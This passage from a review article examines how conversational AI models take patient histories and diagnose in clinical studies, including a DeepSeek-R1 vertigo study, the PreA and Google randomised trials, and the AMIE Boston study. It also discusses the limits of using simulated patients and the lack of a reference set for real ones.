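In *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a system based on DeepSeek-R1 on outpatients with vertigo or dizziness at five Chinese centres. The history matters unusually much for vertigo, because doctors distinguish its common causes largely by how long the attacks last, what triggers them and what other symptoms come with them. A nurse read the system's questions aloud and typed the patients' replies. The system asked about 12 questions in nine minutes and received no examination or test results. The specialist who treated the patient then made a diagnosis without seeing the system's answer.

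The system agreed with the specialist on 140 of 176 patients (79.6%). The most common diagnosis was vestibular migraine (45 patients), so a system that always gave that diagnosis would have been right 26% of the time.

To check how reliable the specialists' diagnoses were, the researchers also had another specialist diagnose 40 patients again from their full records, ten with each of the four most common disorders. The new diagnosis matched the original for 35 of them (κ = 0.83).

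| Disorder | System agreed with the treating specialist | Other specialist agreed, from the full record |
|---|---|---|
| Benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (brief spinning set off by head movement) | 43 of 44 (98%) | 10 of 10 |
| Ménière disease (attacks with hearing symptoms) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 9 of 10 |
| Vestibular migraine | 32 of 45 (71%) | 7 of 10 |
| Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (a chronic form) | 19 of 28 (68%) | 9 of 10 |

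If the other specialist had agreed at these rates across all 147 patients with the four disorders, the overall figure would have been about 87%, compared with 82% for the system. For vestibular migraine, the system agreed with the treating specialist about as often as the other specialist did, so some of its apparent errors may be cases on which specialists also disagree. For the chronic dizziness, the gap is larger and probably reflects something the system missed. Ten records per disorder are too few to be sure of either point, and the other specialist relied on the treating specialist's notes.

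Lu and colleagues excluded 14 patients whose diagnosis the specialists left open. The system gave them all a definite diagnosis, so it couldn't recognise cases that an expert would leave undecided. The nurses removed filler words and self-corrections from the patients' replies, and nobody checked how faithfully they typed the rest. The model therefore received tidier language than it would from patients at home. In its 36 disagreements with the specialists, the model never mistook a life-threatening disease for a harmless one, but hardly any of these patients had a life-threatening disease.

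### Randomised trials of chatbots before a visit

The Boston study had no control group, which a randomised trial provides. The largest randomised trial on history-taking tested a chatbot called PreA at two hospitals in western China. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) assigned 2,069 patients to use PreA alone, use it with help from staff, or see the specialist without it. PreA took a history in about nine turns and wrote the specialist a report with possible diagnoses and tests.

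Consultations lasted 3.14 minutes for patients who had used PreA alone and 4.41 minutes for those who had not. Specialists spent about 0.2 minutes longer reading the reports, so they saved a net of roughly one minute per patient. Patients spent more time in total because the chat took 3.5 minutes. Patients found communication easier after using PreA, and specialists found its reports much more useful than the usual note of age and sex. Staff help made no significant difference.

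The main results are about time and experience. A shorter consultation may mean that PreA had already asked the necessary questions, or that the specialist asked too few. To judge the content, Tao and colleagues compared PreA's reports with the specialists' own notes. The histories agreed in 65.8% of cases. Disagreement was rare, at 2.8% to 5.7% across the parts of the report. In the remaining cases, roughly three in ten for the history, the specialist had written nothing to compare.

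When a specialist had written a note, it agreed with PreA's report more than 90% of the time, but the specialists had read the report first, so the two sources weren't independent. A classifier couldn't distinguish notes on patients who had used PreA from notes on other patients, which is some evidence against wholesale copying. Specialists may still have accepted particular facts from the report without asking about them again.

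*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google trial in the United States with people who wanted to prepare for an appointment. The trial compared a chatbot that follows a set sequence, starting with questions about symptoms and history, with the same model under minimal instructions. Clinicians rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive at every step, compared with 50.6% of those with minimal instructions. Of the participants who answered the survey, 73.8% felt prepared after the structured version, compared with 57.0% after the version with minimal instructions.

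Both chatbots used the same model, so the difference comes from the instructions. But only 802 of the 5,960 people assigned to a chatbot contributed a conversation to the analysis. Of those who started a chat, the researchers kept 50% in the structured groups and 42% in the control group. They excluded the rest mostly because the conversations were empty or not about health. The people left in each group may therefore differ in more than the chatbot they used.

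The clinicians' and participants' ratings of the same conversations were not significantly correlated. Tan and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the two measure different things. It also means that patient satisfaction can't substitute for a clinician's judgement of a history. The trial recorded no diagnoses, so it can't show which group's ratings, if either, were more accurate.

*Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes another design, at a Chinese hospital where the average outpatient visit takes about nine minutes. When a patient books an appointment, a computer randomly decides whether to send them a link to a chatbot. Researchers can then compare everyone who got the link, including those who never opened it, with everyone who did not. This avoids the kind of loss that affected Google's trial.

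### Why a real patient has no reference set

Measuring coverage requires a reference set of facts about the patient, which the case writer supplies when the patient is simulated or played by an actor. For a real patient, nobody else knows the full set, and the patient may not either.

Suppose the man with chest pain talks to a chatbot and then to a doctor. The chatbot learns that the pain is sharp, that lying flat makes it worse, that leaning forward eases it and that he smokes. The doctor's note lists the cold, the smoking and the father's heart attack. The pooled list has six facts, of which the chatbot obtained four (0.67) and the doctor three (0.50). The man's true list has ten facts, so the real scores are 0.4 and 0.3, but no one at the clinic can calculate them. Neither the chatbot nor the doctor asked about breathlessness, and no one could tell this from the records. The pooled list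 is even less reliable if the doctor reads the chatbot's report first, as in Boston and in the PreA trial.

Reviewing the patient's chart later provides a reference diagnosis. Over eight weeks, test results come back, specialists give their opinions and some illnesses become easier to recognise. Reviewers who haven't seen the model's answer can then decide what the patient had, with more information than anyone had on the day. They can also check the transcript to see whether the model asked about the findings typical of that disease.

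The method works best when a test confirmed the diagnosis, as happened for 46 of the 98 patients in Boston. For the other 52, the final diagnosis was a doctor's judgement. Many urgent complaints go away by themselves, and then the chart contains only the doctor's first impression. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these 52 patients, though not significantly. Illnesses that need no test may be easier to recognise. But the doctors had also received AMIE's list of possible diagnoses before the visit, and if a doctor adopted one of them, AMIE would have been counted as correct even if the diagnosis was wrong.

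Lu and colleagues avoided this influence by not showing the specialists the system's answers, but they didn't follow the patients afterwards. A study could do both by having a doctor see the patient without the transcript and reviewers read the chart two months later, which would give a more independent diagnosis. It still wouldn't show how the patient would have answered questions that nobody asked. A second interview by an experienced doctor could recover some of those answers, although patients may remember more, or tell the story differently, the second time.

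### Where people and simulated patients give different results

| Study | Who answered | Result | Comparison in the same study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohamed and colleagues | Simulated patients, 60 hard cases | 27% correct, average of five models | 48% for resident physicians |
| Tu and colleagues | Trained actors | AMIE more accurate than physicians | AMIE about as accurate from the physicians' interviews |
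| Bean and colleagues | Members of the public | Under 34.5% named a relevant condition | 60.7% for simulated users |
| Brodeur and colleagues | Clinic patients | AMIE's first diagnosis right in 56% | No control group |
| Lu and colleagues | Clinic patients | 79.6% agreement with the specialist | 87.5% between specialists, on 40 patients |

The clinic scores are higher than most scores from simulated patients, but the patients were not comparable. The exam questions and journal reports used to create simulated patients overrepresent rare and puzzling diseases, while the Boston patients had ordinary urgent complaints and the Chinese patients came to a specialist clinic with one symptom. So the higher scores are not evidence that real people are easier to question than simulated patients.

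In the vertigo study, DeepSeek-R1 diagnosed 65.6% of 227 written histories correctly and agreed with the specialist on 79.6% of the patients it questioned. The written histories came from different people, and 89 of them were invented cases that overrepresented rare disorders. Lu and colleagues warn that comparing the two figures can't show whether asking helped. To find out, they would need to give the same patients both a questionnaire and an interview. The study therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the paired experiments, in which models such as those in CRAFT-MD lost accuracy when they had to ask.

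The conflicting results on doctors are harder to explain. Resident physicians diagnosed MedRoundsQA's simulated patients far more accurately than the models did, whereas AMIE did better than experienced physicians with actors. Unfamiliarity with text chat can't fully explain this, because the residents in MedRoundsQA probably typed their questions too. Google had trained AMIE specifically for medical interviews, whereas MedRoundsQA tested mostly general models on 60 deliberately difficult cases. Testing the same doctors and models with both actors and simulated patients would show how much of the disagreement comes from the type of patient.

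Brodeur and colleagues note that real patients also gave AMIE consistently worse ratings for trust than actors had in simulation. Fewer than half of the Boston patients felt that it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. Actors have no private information to protect, but a patient who doubts that a chat is confidential may withhold important information. A simulated patient will do so only if someone has programmed it to.

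The Oxford result also shows a limit of the fidelity audits. A simulated user can repeat its scenario without error and still be much better than people at giving a chatbot the information it needs.
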